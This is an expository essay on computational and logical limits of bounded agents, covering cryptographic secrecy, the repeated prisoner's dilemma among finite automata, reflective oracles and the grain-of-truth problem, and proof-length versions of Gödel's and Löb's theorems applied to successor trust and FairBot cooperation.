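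With a 128-bit key and a million-bit message, at most $2^{128}$ of the $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible messages fit the ciphertext. If all messages were equally likely beforehand, an unlimited eavesdropper gains at least 999,872 bits of information about the message. Ordinary text is even less secure. *Shannon’s Theory of Secrecy Systems*, a textbook chapter, uses the term *unicity distance* for the amount of ciphertext needed to determine the key. When English text is stored at eight bits a letter, roughly six of those bits are predictable, so about 20 letters are typically enough to determine a 128-bit key. The message has 125,000 letters, so an eavesdropper who could try every key would almost certainly find only one readable message.

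Trying $2^{128}$ keys at a billion billion a second would take about 11 trillion years, but there could be a faster attack. The message's safety therefore depends on an assumption. The standard one is that Alice and Bob's cipher contains a *pseudorandom generator*, a program that stretches the key into a million bits that no feasible program can tell from coin tosses noticeably better than chance. Alice then uses those bits as she would a one-time pad.

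The assumption rules out a program that could tell, 60% of the time, which of two messages Alice had sent. Someone could use such a program to test whether a string came from the generator or from coin tosses. They would choose one of the two messages by coin toss, encrypt it with the string, and have the program guess which message it was. The program would be right 60% of the time if the string came from the generator, but only half the time if it came from coin tosses, because the one-time pad would then hide which message it was. The program would therefore distinguish the generator from coin tosses, contrary to the assumption.

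Pseudorandom generators exist if and only if there are *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that either exists, and a proof would also show that P differs from NP. Stinson (1995), in *Cryptography*, suggests calling a system computationally secure if the best algorithm for breaking it needs at least a very large number of operations. Nobody has proved that any practical cipher with a key much shorter than the message meets this standard.

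Shannon's limit concerns information. The ciphertext contains just as much information about the message when the eavesdropper is an ordinary computer, but the computer can't extract it. More computing power wouldn't give Alice and Bob perfect secrecy. They succeed because the eavesdropper's computing power is limited and because they accept slightly less than perfect secrecy, since an eavesdropper who guesses a key at random still has one chance in $2^{128}$ of being right.

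### One hundred rounds of the prisoner's dilemma

In the *prisoner's dilemma*, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both score more if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

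Suppose they play 100 rounds and both know the number. Both defect in round 100, because no later round can reward cooperation. Since they will defect in round 100 whatever happens, cooperation in round 99 can't be rewarded either, and the same reasoning, called *backward induction*, applies back to round 1. In every Nash equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone, both players defect in all 100 rounds. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) notes that people in experiments don't play this way.

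Limiting the players' memory can change the result. A *finite automaton* has a fixed number of internal states. Its current state determines its move, and that state and the opponent's move together determine the next state. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, needs two states. Against tit-for-tat, the most profitable strategy is to cooperate for 99 rounds and defect in the last.

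That takes 100 states. Tit-for-tat always cooperates during the first 99 rounds, so the automaton receives the same signal every time. If it returned to an earlier state during those rounds, it would repeat the same cycle of cooperative states and never defect. The table gives totals over 100 rounds when a lone defector receives 5, as here, and when it receives 4.

| Moves against tit-for-tat | States needed | Total if a lone defector gets 5 | Total if a lone defector gets 4 |
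|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate throughout | 1 | 300 | 300 |
| Defect throughout | 1 | 104 | 103 |
| Defect in rounds 50 and 100 only | 50 | 301 | 299 |
| Defect from round 99 on | 99 | 300 | 299 |
| Defect in round 100 only | 100 | 302 | 301 |

With the lower payoff, no automaton with fewer than 100 states scores above 300 against tit-for-tat, so two players using tit-for-tat are in equilibrium. Scott Aaronson's essay *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) uses this payoff and reports that, more generally, cooperation is an equilibrium among automata with at least 2 states but fewer states than there are rounds.

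With the payoff of 5, two players using tit-for-tat are in equilibrium only if the automata have at most 49 states. An automaton with 50 states can defect every fiftieth round. Its defection in round 50 earns 2 extra points but loses it 3 in round 51, when tit-for-tat retaliates. Its defection in round 100 earns another 2, and the game ends before tit-for-tat can retaliate. So the claim in *Rationality and Complexity*, a set of course slides, that tit-for-tat is "always an equilibrium" for automata with fewer states than rounds is true only for some payoffs.

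Cooperation is still an equilibrium with up to 99 states if both players use a harsher two-state strategy, *grim trigger*, which cooperates until the opponent defects and then defects forever. A player who first defects against it in round $t$ scores at most

$$3(t-1)+5+(100-t)=2t+102,$$

which is above 300 only if $t=100$, and waiting until round 100 takes 100 states.

The unlimited players could have used tit-for-tat too. It wasn't an equilibrium for them because an equilibrium has to withstand every alternative that the players could use. Write $u(d,s)$ for the score of strategy $d$ against strategy $s$. Two players who both use $s$ are in equilibrium, within a class $A$ of strategies, if

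$$\forall d\in A:\quad u(d,s)\le u(s,s).$$

Replacing $A$ with a smaller class that still contains $s$ removes some of the alternatives, so $s$ may become an equilibrium although it wasn't one before. The theorem that unlimited players must defect therefore doesn't extend to limited players. Both players know the payoffs and the number of rounds in either version, so the difference is due entirely to the class of agents, not missing information.

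### Machines that can count and still cooperate

*On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* attributes the result to players lacking the memory to count the rounds, so that they in effect treat the game as infinite. That explanation fits the small automata above, but cooperation can also survive among machines that can count the rounds.

Abraham Neyman proved this in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985). His *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* restates the theorem for any whole number $k$ and a long enough game of $T$ rounds. If the limits on the number of states in both players' automata lie between $T^{1/k}$ and $T^k$, some equilibrium gives the players an average payoff within $1/k$ of the cooperative one. In this equilibrium, the players choose their automata at random. For $k=4$ and 10,000 rounds, if that is long enough, the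 limits could be anywhere from 10 to $10^{16}$ states.

Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis proved a related result in 1994, and their proof shows how cooperation can survive. Each player opens with a random sequence of moves, which the course slides call a "business card". After some rounds that even out the scores, the players cooperate for a long stretch. Each then shows that it remembers both cards by playing a combination of them, and the cycle repeats unless someone makes a mistake, which leads to permanent defection.

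Remembering a card of 20 moves takes about a million states, because the automaton must end up in a different state for each of the $2^{20}$ possible cards. The players choose the length of the cards so that remembering them takes nearly all the states they are allowed. An automaton that also kept track of when the game was about to end would exceed the limit. The exchanges take up a small share of the rounds, so the average payoff stays close to 3.

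*Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* criticizes the automata approach because it usually produces cooperation by "exhausting" the machine with a pattern so complicated that following it takes all the machine's power. This seems a fair objection if the result is meant to explain why people cooperate. Yue and Mengrui, in *On Complexity as Bounded Rationality*, also point out that the equilibrium is fragile, since a player with a larger automaton could do better.

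The cooperation disappears if the limits are high enough. *Computer Science and Game Theory*, a survey, reports another result of Papadimitriou and Yannakakis, that constant defection is the only equilibrium in a game of $n$ rounds if both automata may have at least $2^{n-1}$ states. For 100 rounds that is about $6\times10^{29}$ states, which requires only 99 bits of memory, less than any pocket calculator has.

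Real computers therefore count as limited in these theorems only when the game is extremely long. Neyman's more general results require the logarithm of the number of states, which is roughly the number of bits of memory, to be small compared with the number of rounds. A computer with a gigabyte of memory has eight billion bits, so the game would have to last far more than eight billion rounds. *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata* shows that limiting only one of the two players in this way can be enough.

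Program length is another measure of a player's limits. *Bounded rationality of restricted Turing machines* cites a 2005 result by Lacote that players can sustain cooperation if and only if the Kolmogorov complexity of one player's strategy is substantially smaller than the number of rounds. Writing down the number one million takes only 20 bits, so here too players can cooperate even when they can count the rounds.

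A restricted set of strategies can also produce cooperation without anyone intending it. In 1980, tit-for-tat beat 13 other entries to win Robert Axelrod's computer tournament for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Axelrod later simulated how such strategies would spread if successful ones multiplied, and cooperation succeeded. Nachbar's *Evolution in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma* attributes this result to the restricted set of strategies, which allowed many cooperative equilibria but no equilibrium of pure defection. In Nachbar's own simulations of the finite game, defectors eventually eliminated cooperation, although partial cooperation could last a long time.

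Other changes to the game can restore cooperation without limiting memory. David Kreps and colleagues showed in 1982 that players can cooperate when they are unsure of each other's options or motives. Programs that can read each other's source code can cooperate even in a single round by proving facts about each other.

### Two learners who predict each other

In *matching pennies*, each player shows heads or tails. The matcher wins a point if the coins match, and the mismatcher wins it if they differ. Each player wants to predict the other without being predictable.

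Elchanan Ben-Porath studied how much a larger automaton gains in games like this one. A matcher with $n$ states can choose a random list of $n$ moves before play begins and repeat it forever. Neyman reports that the mismatcher gains almost nothing in the long run from extra states unless their number is exponential in $n$. With somewhat more than $2^n$ states, it can win nearly every round.

For $n=100$, this again means a difference of only about 100 bits of memory. The matcher's list is part of its design, so it needs only seven bits to keep track of its place. The mismatcher needs 100 bits to remember the list as it hears it. The number of states measures working memory and does not include information built into the machine.

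Learning to predict an opponent is harder if the opponent is also learning. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied infinitely repeated games in which players start with beliefs about each other's strategies, update them by the rules of probability, and always choose the best response to their current beliefs. They proved that the players come to predict each other and approach an equilibrium if each initially gave some positive probability to the other's actual strategy. This condition is called a *grain of truth*. The prior probability may be tiny, because any positive prior probability limits the total loss from bad predictions, as it does for the weighted mixture of sources in sequence prediction.

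The condition is hard to meet. In 1997 John Nachbar proved that, for many repeated games, players can't have all the properties this picture of learning seems to require. Suppose each player considers some set of strategies plausible, and each set contains simple variations on its members. If the players' beliefs let them learn to predict every plausible opponent, then for at least one player, no plausible strategy is a best response given that player's beliefs.

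Suppose two deterministic players play matching pennies, the plausible strategies are all the computable ones, and the matcher's own strategy is computable. Then, as in Putnam's argument, some computable mismatcher always does the opposite, so the matcher loses every round. The matcher never learns to predict this opponent, because it would eventually start winning if it did. So a matcher that learns to predict all plausible opponents must use a strategy outside the plausible set. A mismatcher that considers only plausible strategies then gives the matcher's actual strategy no probability, which means its beliefs lack a grain of truth.

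This is a diagonal argument in which the environment contains another learner. The problem comes from the class of agents rather than from missing data, and giving both players more computing power doesn't remove it. For example, machines with a halting oracle can predict every ordinary program, but they can't all predict each other.

*On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) proves that in some games, perfectly rational players who don't know each other's payoffs can't learn to predict their opponents even approximately, whatever learning rule they use. A player's attempt to predict its opponent affects its own next move, and the opponent may respond to that move by changing its behavior, which makes the prediction wrong. As a result, the predicted probabilities differ substantially from the true ones "a positive fraction of the time".

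A variation on matching pennies shows how the players' private payoffs contribute. Suppose the matcher gets 1.02 points for matching heads, 1 for matching tails and nothing otherwise, and cares only about the present round. If it expects heads with probability $p$, it is indifferent between its moves only when

$$1.02\,p = 1-p,$$

or $p\approx 0.495$. At any other value it has one best move and doesn't randomize. The opponent doesn't know about the extra 0.02, so it has no reason to choose exactly that probability. The opponent's payoffs have a similar private quirk. Both players will then normally make definite moves, and if both predicted correctly, one of them would be choosing to lose. At least one prediction must be badly wrong.

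Part of this limit comes from missing information, because no amount of computation reveals a payoff that the opponent keeps private. If the payoffs were known, both players could work out the game's only equilibrium and play it. Brcic and Yampolskiy place the unpredictability of rational agents in their induction category, where too many explanations fit the data so far. This classification leaves out the feedback that makes an opponent's behavior change as the player learns about it.

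The 2001 theorem also depends on perfect rationality. A player that randomizes when it is nearly indifferent between moves loses a little of its payoff but avoids the sudden switches that make prediction fail. In 2003 Foster and Young described players who test hypotheses about their opponents, respond almost optimally, and play close to equilibrium most of the time. The theorem does not cover a finite player that is slightly irrational in this way.

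### Which strategies to consider

The *grain-of-truth problem* is to find a large set of strategies that contains the best responses of players whose beliefs cover that set. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) begins with a small set that works for the infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma. Strategy $\pi_t$ cooperates until round $t$ or until the opponent defects, and then defects forever. The set also includes the strategy that never defects unless the opponent does. A player who believes that the opponent uses one of these strategies should cooperate until a defection seems likely soon and then defect forever, which is itself a strategy in the set.

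Adding tit-for-tat to the set breaks this property. Suppose a player values each round half as much as the one before, with the original payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Cooperating with tit-for-tat forever is worth

$$3+\tfrac32+\tfrac34+\cdots=6,$$

and defecting forever is worth $5+\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\cdots=6$. But defecting and cooperating in alternate rounds earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, which is worth

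$$5+\tfrac54+\tfrac5{16}+\cdots\approx 6.67.$$

A player who is almost certain of facing tit-for-tat should therefore start alternating. Alternation isn't in the set, so the opponent assigned it zero probability.

A prior can't give positive weight to every possible strategy, because there are too many of them. It can give positive weight to every computable strategy, but the best response to a mixture of all of these is generally uncomputable, so it falls outside the set. Leike and colleagues observe that a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than its environment, and two agents can't each be more powerful than the other.

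### Oracles that answer questions about themselves

Leike and colleagues solve the problem with a *reflective oracle*, which Benya Fallenstein and others had introduced the year before. The oracle answers questions about programs that toss coins and may themselves consult the oracle. A question consists of a program $T$, an input $x$ and a number $p$, and asks whether $T$ outputs 1 on $x$ with probability greater than $p$. For a program that always gives an answer of 0 or 1, the rules are:

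- If the probability is above $p$, the oracle answers "yes".
- If the probability is below $p$, it answers "no".
- If the probability is exactly $p$, it may answer at random.

If the program may run forever, the oracle has some additional freedom in its answers.

A program can ask the oracle whether the program itself will output 1 with probability above 1/2, then output 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". Let $q$ be the probability that the oracle answers "yes", so the program outputs 1 with probability $1-q$. If $q$ were above 1/2, the program would output 1 less than half the time, so the oracle would always have to answer "no", making $q$ zero. If $q$ were below 1/2, the oracle would have to answer "yes", making $q$ one. Only $q=1/2$ is consistent, so the oracle answers "yes" or "no" with equal probability. A halting oracle's answers can't be random, which is why it can't answer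 questions about programs that use it.

The same reasoning resolves matching pennies. The matcher asks whether the mismatcher is more likely to show heads and copies the answer. The mismatcher asks the same about the matcher and plays the opposite of the answer. If either player favored one side, the other would respond with a definite move, which would force the first player to change. The only consistent answers make both players choose heads half the time. Each can then predict the other's probabilities correctly. Neither player can be exploited, as with a calibrated forecaster whose coin tosses are secret, but here both players randomize.

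Let the set of strategies contain everything that a coin-tossing program with a reflective oracle can compute. This includes all computable strategies. It also contains a mixture that gives positive weight to every member, and best responses to the beliefs of the players about each other. For a player $i$ with prior $w_i$ over possible environments, let $\mu_i$ be the actual environment, made up of the game and the other players' strategies. The set then satisfies both parts of the grain-of-truth condition:

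$$w_i(\mu_i)>0 \quad\text{and}\quad \text{some best response to } w_i \text{ is in the set.}$$

Leike and colleagues prove that reflective oracles can't serve as halting oracles and that at least one reflective oracle is limit-computable. Their algorithm for computing it numbers all possible questions. At stage $k$, it searches for approximate answers to the first $k$ questions that are consistent with running the programs for $k$ steps. If a set of answers later turns out to be inconsistent, the algorithm goes back and tries another, and the answers converge in the limit.

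### The limit-computable version

A grain of truth doesn't guarantee that players do well when they have to learn both the game and their opponents. If one wrong move can do permanent damage, a Bayesian player may forever avoid a harmless move it believes is dangerous. Leike and colleagues therefore used *Thompson sampling*, in which the player draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then draws again. This makes the player explore enough to learn.

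In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), including Leike and Taylor, say that the 2016 paper did not give a fully correct formulation or proof of a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, because it concentrated on unknown games. They give a proof for Bayesian players in known repeated games. They also extend the oracles to programs with more than two possible outputs and show that all the strategies involved can be limit-computable.

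Their main theorem for unknown games concerns a fixed group of limit-computable players who use Thompson sampling. In any computable game, and for any tolerance $\varepsilon>0$, the probability that a given player's strategy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best response to the others approaches 1 as play continues. This is consistent with Foster and Young's result because these players act on randomly drawn hypotheses instead of always choosing the best response to their beliefs, and they need only come close to the best response.

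All the agents in these theorems consult the same oracle, and that matters as much as the oracle's power. Suppose two drivers approach each other on a narrow road, and each keeps left if the oracle says the other is more likely to keep left, and right otherwise. An oracle that answers "yes" to both drivers is consistent, and so is one that answers "no" to both. The drivers pass safely if they share either oracle, but they crash if each uses a different one, even though both oracles are consistent.

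Wyeth and colleagues say that programs can approximate their solution arbitrarily closely. But a finite player has to stop at some point, and two players who stop at different stages may be using different answers. The theorem doesn't give a stage after which their answers are sure to agree closely enough. Finite players would need some other way to coordinate, such as agreeing in advance to stop at the same stage. They would then have the same answers, but those answers might not yet be consistent with what the players do.

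## Finite versions of Gödel's and Löb's theorems

An agent that reasons about other agents may also have to reason about itself. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem and Löb's theorem limit what a reasoner can prove about its own proofs when those proofs can be any length. Finite versions of the two theorems cover proofs with a limited number of symbols.

Here, a *theory* is a set of axioms and rules whose proofs a program can check. The standard example is Peano arithmetic (PA), which has axioms for adding and multiplying whole numbers and for proof by induction. A theory is *consistent* if it never proves a contradiction such as $0=1$. Gödel's second theorem states that no consistent theory containing a modest amount of arithmetic can prove its own consistency.

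The inclusion argument applies to this theorem. A reasoner limited to proofs of a billion symbols has fewer proofs than an unlimited one, so it can't prove its theory's consistency either. But if it will never write a proof longer than $n$ symbols, it may only need to know that no proof of at most $n$ symbols leads to a contradiction. Let $\mathrm{Con}_T(n)$ be the statement that theory $T$ has no proof of $0=1$ with at most $n$ symbols.

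### No contradiction within n symbols

If $T$ is consistent, it can prove $\mathrm{Con}_T(n)$ for any particular $n$ by checking that no string of up to $n$ symbols is a proof of $0=1$. Freund and Pakhomov (2017), in *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency*, point out that the number of candidates is exponential in $n$. If proofs are written in bits, proving $\mathrm{Con}_T(1000)$ this way requires checking each of the roughly $10^{301}$ strings of 1,000 bits.

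In *Incompleteness in the finite domain*, Pudlák (2016) reviews his 1986 result that PA and many other theories $T$ have much shorter proofs of $\mathrm{Con}_T(n)$, with length only polynomial in $n$. The method starts from the most natural argument for consistency, that the axioms are true, the rules lead from truths only to truths, and $0=1$ is false. Making this argument about PA inside PA would require a formula that defines truth for every sentence of arithmetic, and Alfred Tarski proved that arithmetic has no such formula. But a proof of at most $n$ symbols contains only sentences of at most $n$ symbols, and PA can define truth for sentences of limited complexity. It defines truth for the simplest sentences by calculation, then for slightly more complex ones in terms of those, and so on. The length of the definition and of the rest of the argument grows only polynomially with $n$.

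Each $n$ needs its own definition of truth, so these proofs don't combine into one proof that PA is consistent. The method also doesn't work for every theory. Pudlák shows that if one of his conjectures is true, some theories with infinitely many axioms have no polynomial-length proofs of their own finite consistency.

These proofs can't be very short, however. Harvey Friedman raised the question of their length in an unpublished 1979 manuscript and proved that it must be at least $n^\varepsilon$ for some positive constant $\varepsilon$. *Goedel's Second* (Friedman, 2017) gives a brief version of the argument, which adapts Gödel's own. Let $A$ be the sentence "$T$ has no proof of $A$ with at most $m$ symbols". If there were such a proof, then $T$ could also prove that it exists, by a symbol-by-symbol check, and this contradicts $A$. Let $h(m)$ be the number of symbols needed for the check,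 and choose $m$ so that $h(m)$ is about $n$. A proof of $A$ within $m$ symbols would then produce a contradiction within about $n$ symbols, so if $T$ has no contradiction that short, $A$ has no proof within $m$ symbols.

This reasoning can be formalized in $T$, so $T$ has a short proof that $\mathrm{Con}_T(n)$ implies $A$. A proof of $\mathrm{Con}_T(n)$ much shorter than $m$ would therefore give a proof of $A$ within $m$ symbols, which is impossible. If checking a proof squares its length, $m$ is about $\sqrt n$. Friedman's 1979 argument used the checking step twice and gave only $n^{1/4}$. He now suspects that checking adds little to a proof's length, which would bring the bound close to $n$. In the 1980s, Pudlák proved a bound of order $n/(\log n)^2$ for one kind of proof system.

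In a 2018 online discussion, Timothy Chow asked about the statement that PA has no proof of $0=1$ shorter than $2^{1000}$ symbols. Urquhart (2018), in *Convincing Edward Nelson that PA is consistent*, replied by citing Pudlák's bound, which implies that proving this one-line statement in PA would take about $10^{295}$ symbols, up to an unknown constant factor.

Pudlák also proved that some finitely axiomatized theories have proofs of $\mathrm{Con}_T(n)$ whose length is at most a constant multiple of $n$. A reasoner that uses such a theory and has room for proofs of $b$ symbols can therefore rule out contradictions in proofs up to some fixed fraction of $b$ in length. It comes close to showing that no proof it has room for ends in a contradiction, although Gödel's theorem still holds.

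The proof wouldn't reassure anyone who had doubts about the theory, because an inconsistent theory proves every statement, including its own consistency. Pudlák makes the same point about ordinary consistency proofs and looks elsewhere for the importance of Gödel's theorem.

### One theory vouching for another

For Pudlák, the important consequence of Gödel's theorem is that no consistent theory can prove the consistency of all the others. In the finite version, the question is how long a proof in one theory must be to show that a stronger theory has no short contradiction. Krajíček and Pudlák (1989), in *Propositional Proof Systems, the Consistency of First Order Theories and the Complexity*, called the answer extremely interesting for the foundations of mathematics. The table shows what logicians know when the weaker theory is PA.

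| Statement | Theory used for the proof | Symbols in the shortest proof |
|---|---|---|
| PA has no contradiction of any length | PA | no proof exists |
| PA has no contradiction within $n$ symbols | PA | at least $n^\varepsilon$, at most a polynomial in $n$ |
| PA has no contradiction within $n$ symbols | PA with the axiom "PA is consistent" | about $\log n$ |
| PA with the axiom "PA is slowly consistent" has no contradiction within $n$ symbols | PA | at most a polynomial in $n$ |
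| PA with the axiom "PA is consistent" has no contradiction within $n$ symbols | PA | unknown |

The proofs in the third row are so short because a theory that proves the general claim can substitute $n$ into it, and writing $n$ takes about $\log n$ symbols. Pudlák notes that this gives another proof of Gödel's theorem. If PA proved its own consistency, it would prove $\mathrm{Con}_{PA}(n)$ in about $\log n$ symbols, but Friedman's bound requires at least $n^\varepsilon$. The finite theorem therefore implies the unlimited one, which is the reverse of the inclusion argument.

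Pudlák conjectures that for every theory $S$ there is a consistent theory $T$ such that $S$ has no polynomial-length proofs of $\mathrm{Con}_T(n)$. A stronger conjecture says this happens whenever $T$ proves that $S$ is consistent. If true, the stronger conjecture would settle the last row of the table.

Nobody can prove either conjecture at present, because each implies that $\mathrm{P} \neq \mathrm{NP}$. The statement $\mathrm{Con}_T(n)$ is the claim that a search through many strings finds nothing. If P equaled NP, every true claim of this kind would have a certificate that a machine could check in polynomial time. One could then build a theory in which every claim with a valid certificate is an axiom. That single theory would have short proofs of $\mathrm{Con}_T(n)$ for every consistent $T$, contrary to the conjectures.

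So the inclusion argument can't turn Gödel's theorem into a theorem about short proofs. If it could, P versus NP would already be settled. The argument fails because the finite statements are much weaker than the general one, which makes the finite reasoner's task easier.

It also matters what the stronger theory adds. Pavel Hrubeš found that one can extend a suitable theory with a true sentence it doesn't prove, and the original theory still has polynomial-length proofs that the extended one has no contradiction within $n$ symbols. His sentence refers to its own proofs and has no other use. Freund and Pakhomov give a more natural example, the "slow consistency" in the table. PA's induction axioms come in levels, and part $x$ of PA uses only the levels up to $x$. Slow consistency is the statement that, for every $x$, part $x$ is consistent if the computation of a certain extremely fast-growing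 function at $x$ finishes. The computation always finishes, but PA can't prove this. PA can't prove slow consistency either, yet it has polynomial-length proofs that PA plus slow consistency has no contradiction within $n$ symbols. Freund and Pakhomov show that their method fails for ordinary consistency, so it doesn't refute Pudlák's conjecture.

Pudlák has proposed several related conjectures. *An Oracle Separating Conjectures about Incompleteness in the Finite Domain* (2019) constructs an oracle relative to which one of them holds and another fails, so arguments that relativize, as plain diagonal arguments do, can't derive the second from the first.

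### Trusting a successor that uses the same theory

Anyone who relies on a theory $T$ presumably believes that what it proves is true. Löb's theorem limits how much of this belief $T$ itself can prove. As nLab's *Löb's theorem* puts it in words, to prove a statement provable, it is enough to prove it under the assumption that it is provable. Writing $\Box\varphi$ for "$T$ proves $\varphi$",

$$\text{if } T \text{ proves } \Box\varphi\to\varphi, \text{ then } T \text{ proves } \varphi .$$

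For example, PA proves "if PA proves the Riemann hypothesis, then it is true" only if PA proves the Riemann hypothesis. Gödel's second theorem is the case where $\varphi$ is $0=1$. If a theory proves that $0=1$ has no proof in that theory, then it proves $\Box(0=1)\to 0=1$, so by Löb's theorem it also proves $0=1$.

Löb's theorem creates a problem for an agent that wants to build another agent. Suppose a machine acts only when $T$ proves that the action is safe, and it is designing a successor that will follow the same rule. The machine tries to prove that everything the successor does will be safe. It knows that the successor will do $a$ only if $T$ proves "$a$ is safe", so it needs to show that if $T$ proves "$a$ is safe", then $a$ is safe. But $T$ proves this implication only for actions that it already proves safe. The machine would have to find those proofs itself, action by action,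 which is the work it was building the successor to do. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* calls this inability to trust a successor with the same axioms the *Löbian obstacle*.

A machine can trust a successor that uses $T$ if its own theory is stronger, for instance $T$ plus an axiom saying that whatever $T$ proves is true. But the successor's own successor then has to use a theory weaker than $T$.

The obstacle also affects formal models of belief. If an agent's beliefs obey the rules that Löb's proof uses, and it believes of every statement "if I believe this, it is true", then it believes every statement. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) shows that the most popular axioms for knowledge and belief have this problem and proposes two sets of axioms that avoid it.

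### Löb's theorem with a limit on proof length

Andrew Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) starts from the observation that real systems have limited memory and speed, whereas Gödel's and Löb's theorems describe systems without those limits. The final version, *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem, and a Robust Cooperation Criterion* (2019), proves a form of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length.

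Let $\Box_m\varphi$ mean that $T$ has a proof of $\varphi$ with at most $m$ symbols. Let $p(k)$ be a statement about a number $k$, and let $f(k)$ be a limit on proof length that grows with $k$. Suppose that $T$ proves

$$\forall k>k_1:\quad \Box_{f(k)}\,p(k)\to p(k).$$

If $f$ grows fast enough, there is a threshold $\hat k$ such that $T$ proves $p(k)$ for all $k>\hat k$.

To grow fast enough, the limit $f(k)$ must eventually exceed $e(c\log k)$ for every constant $c$, where $e(m)$ is the number of symbols that $T$ needs to verify a proof of $m$ symbols. The logarithm appears because any proof about a particular $k$ has to mention $k$, which takes about $\log k$ symbols. Since $e(m)$ grows only polynomially in $m$, $f(k)=k$ is more than enough.

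The proof uses a sentence $\psi(k)$ that says "if $T$ proves $\psi(k)$ within $g(k)$ symbols, then $p(k)$", where $g$ grows slightly faster than $\log k$. The reasoning, all of which $T$ can carry out, goes as follows:

1. Suppose $T$ proves $\psi(k)$ within $g(k)$ symbols.
2. Then $T$ can verify that proof, using about $e(g(k))$ more symbols.
3. From $\psi(k)$ and the fact that $\psi(k)$ has such a proof, $T$ derives $p(k)$. The total length is below $f(k)$ when $k$ is large.
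4. By the hypothesis of the theorem, $p(k)$ is then true.
5. So if $T$ proves $\psi(k)$ within $g(k)$ symbols, $p(k)$ is true. But this is exactly what $\psi(k)$ says, so $T$ has now proved $\psi(k)$ for every large $k$ at once.
6. Applying that proof to one particular $k$ takes on the order of $\log k$ symbols, which is within $g(k)$. The supposition in step 1 is therefore correct, and $p(k)$ follows.

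Löb's theorem thus still applies to an agent with a limit on proof length. Unless the agent already has a general proof of its successor's conclusions, it can't have a single proof that those conclusions are true at every large limit.

It can, however, trust a successor with one fixed limit. For any statement $\varphi$ and any particular $m$, a theory such as PA proves $\Box_m\varphi\to\varphi$, and limited truth definitions keep the length of the proof polynomial in $m$. So an agent that can write long enough proofs can show that a successor restricted to proofs of at most a million symbols will never prove an unsafe action safe. This is consistent with bounded Löb because each value of $m$ needs its own proof, and the proofs get longer as $m$ grows.

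However, the limits may shrink from one generation to the next. If the agent needs ten times as many symbols as its successor's limit, then an agent with room for $10^{12}$ symbols can start a line of successors whose limits are $10^{11}$, $10^{10}$ and so on, down to $10^6$ after six generations. Friedman's and Pudlák's lower bounds apply to these proofs of trust too, since $\varphi$ could be $0=1$. The bounds fall slightly short of $m$, so they don't rule out trust in a successor with the same limit.

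### Programs that cooperate by reading each other's code

The reasoning that obstructs trust also lets programs cooperate in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. The program *FairBot* receives its opponent's code and searches for a proof of at most $k$ symbols that the opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. FairBot never cooperates with a defector if the theory it searches in proves only true statements.

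Two copies of FairBot cooperate with each other when their limit $k$ is large, though one might expect each to find no proof about the other's move and defect. Let $p(k)$ be "FairBot with limit $k$ cooperates with its copy". It follows from the code that if $p(k)$ has a proof within $k$ symbols, FairBot will find it and cooperate, which makes $p(k)$ true. This is the hypothesis of bounded Löb with $f(k)=k$. So $T$ proves $p(k)$ for every large $k$, and each such proof is short enough for both programs to find.

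Critch's blog post *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4* adds that two FairBots with different limits also cooperate if both limits are large enough and each allows a little extra for the length of the opponent's code. The post explains that Pudlák's earlier theorems weren't enough because statements about these programs often mention the limits on the proofs. Critch therefore needed a version of Löb's theorem in which the limit is a variable.

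Löb's theorem can lead to defection as well as cooperation. Consider a program that defects if it finds a proof that it will defect, and otherwise cooperates. By the same reasoning, it finds such a proof and defects whatever its opponents do. The post describes IndignationBot, which defects even against a program that always cooperates. Critch concludes that infinite computing power is "not to blame for the weirdness". He also suspects that neural networks designed for abstract reasoning could behave this way, but doesn't prove it.

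The theorem requires the limit to be large, and a program that tries every string in turn may never reach it. If the shortest proof of cooperation has 1,000 bits, a blind search must check up to $10^{301}$ strings. The programmers could avoid the search by supplying the proof with the code, since checking a proof is quick.

This differs from cooperation among small automata in the repeated game, which disappears when the machines have enough states. Programs that rely on Löb's theorem cooperate at every limit above the threshold, and with no limit. They can cooperate because each can read the other's code.

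### Probabilities for arithmetic

A reasoner could give up certainty and assign probabilities to mathematical statements. Putnam, who used a diagonal argument to defeat every computable predictor, also required an inductive logic to use a language rich enough to express scientific hypotheses. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, show that this requirement conflicts with computability once the language includes arithmetic.

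They begin with three conditions that Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir used in 1982. Every truth of arithmetic gets probability 1. If two statements can't both be true, the probability that one of them is true is the sum of their probabilities. The probability that at least one number has a property is the limit, as $n$ grows, of the probability that at least one number up to $n$ has it. The third condition, called the *Gaifman condition*, seems harmless, since 0, 1, 2 and so on are all the numbers there are.

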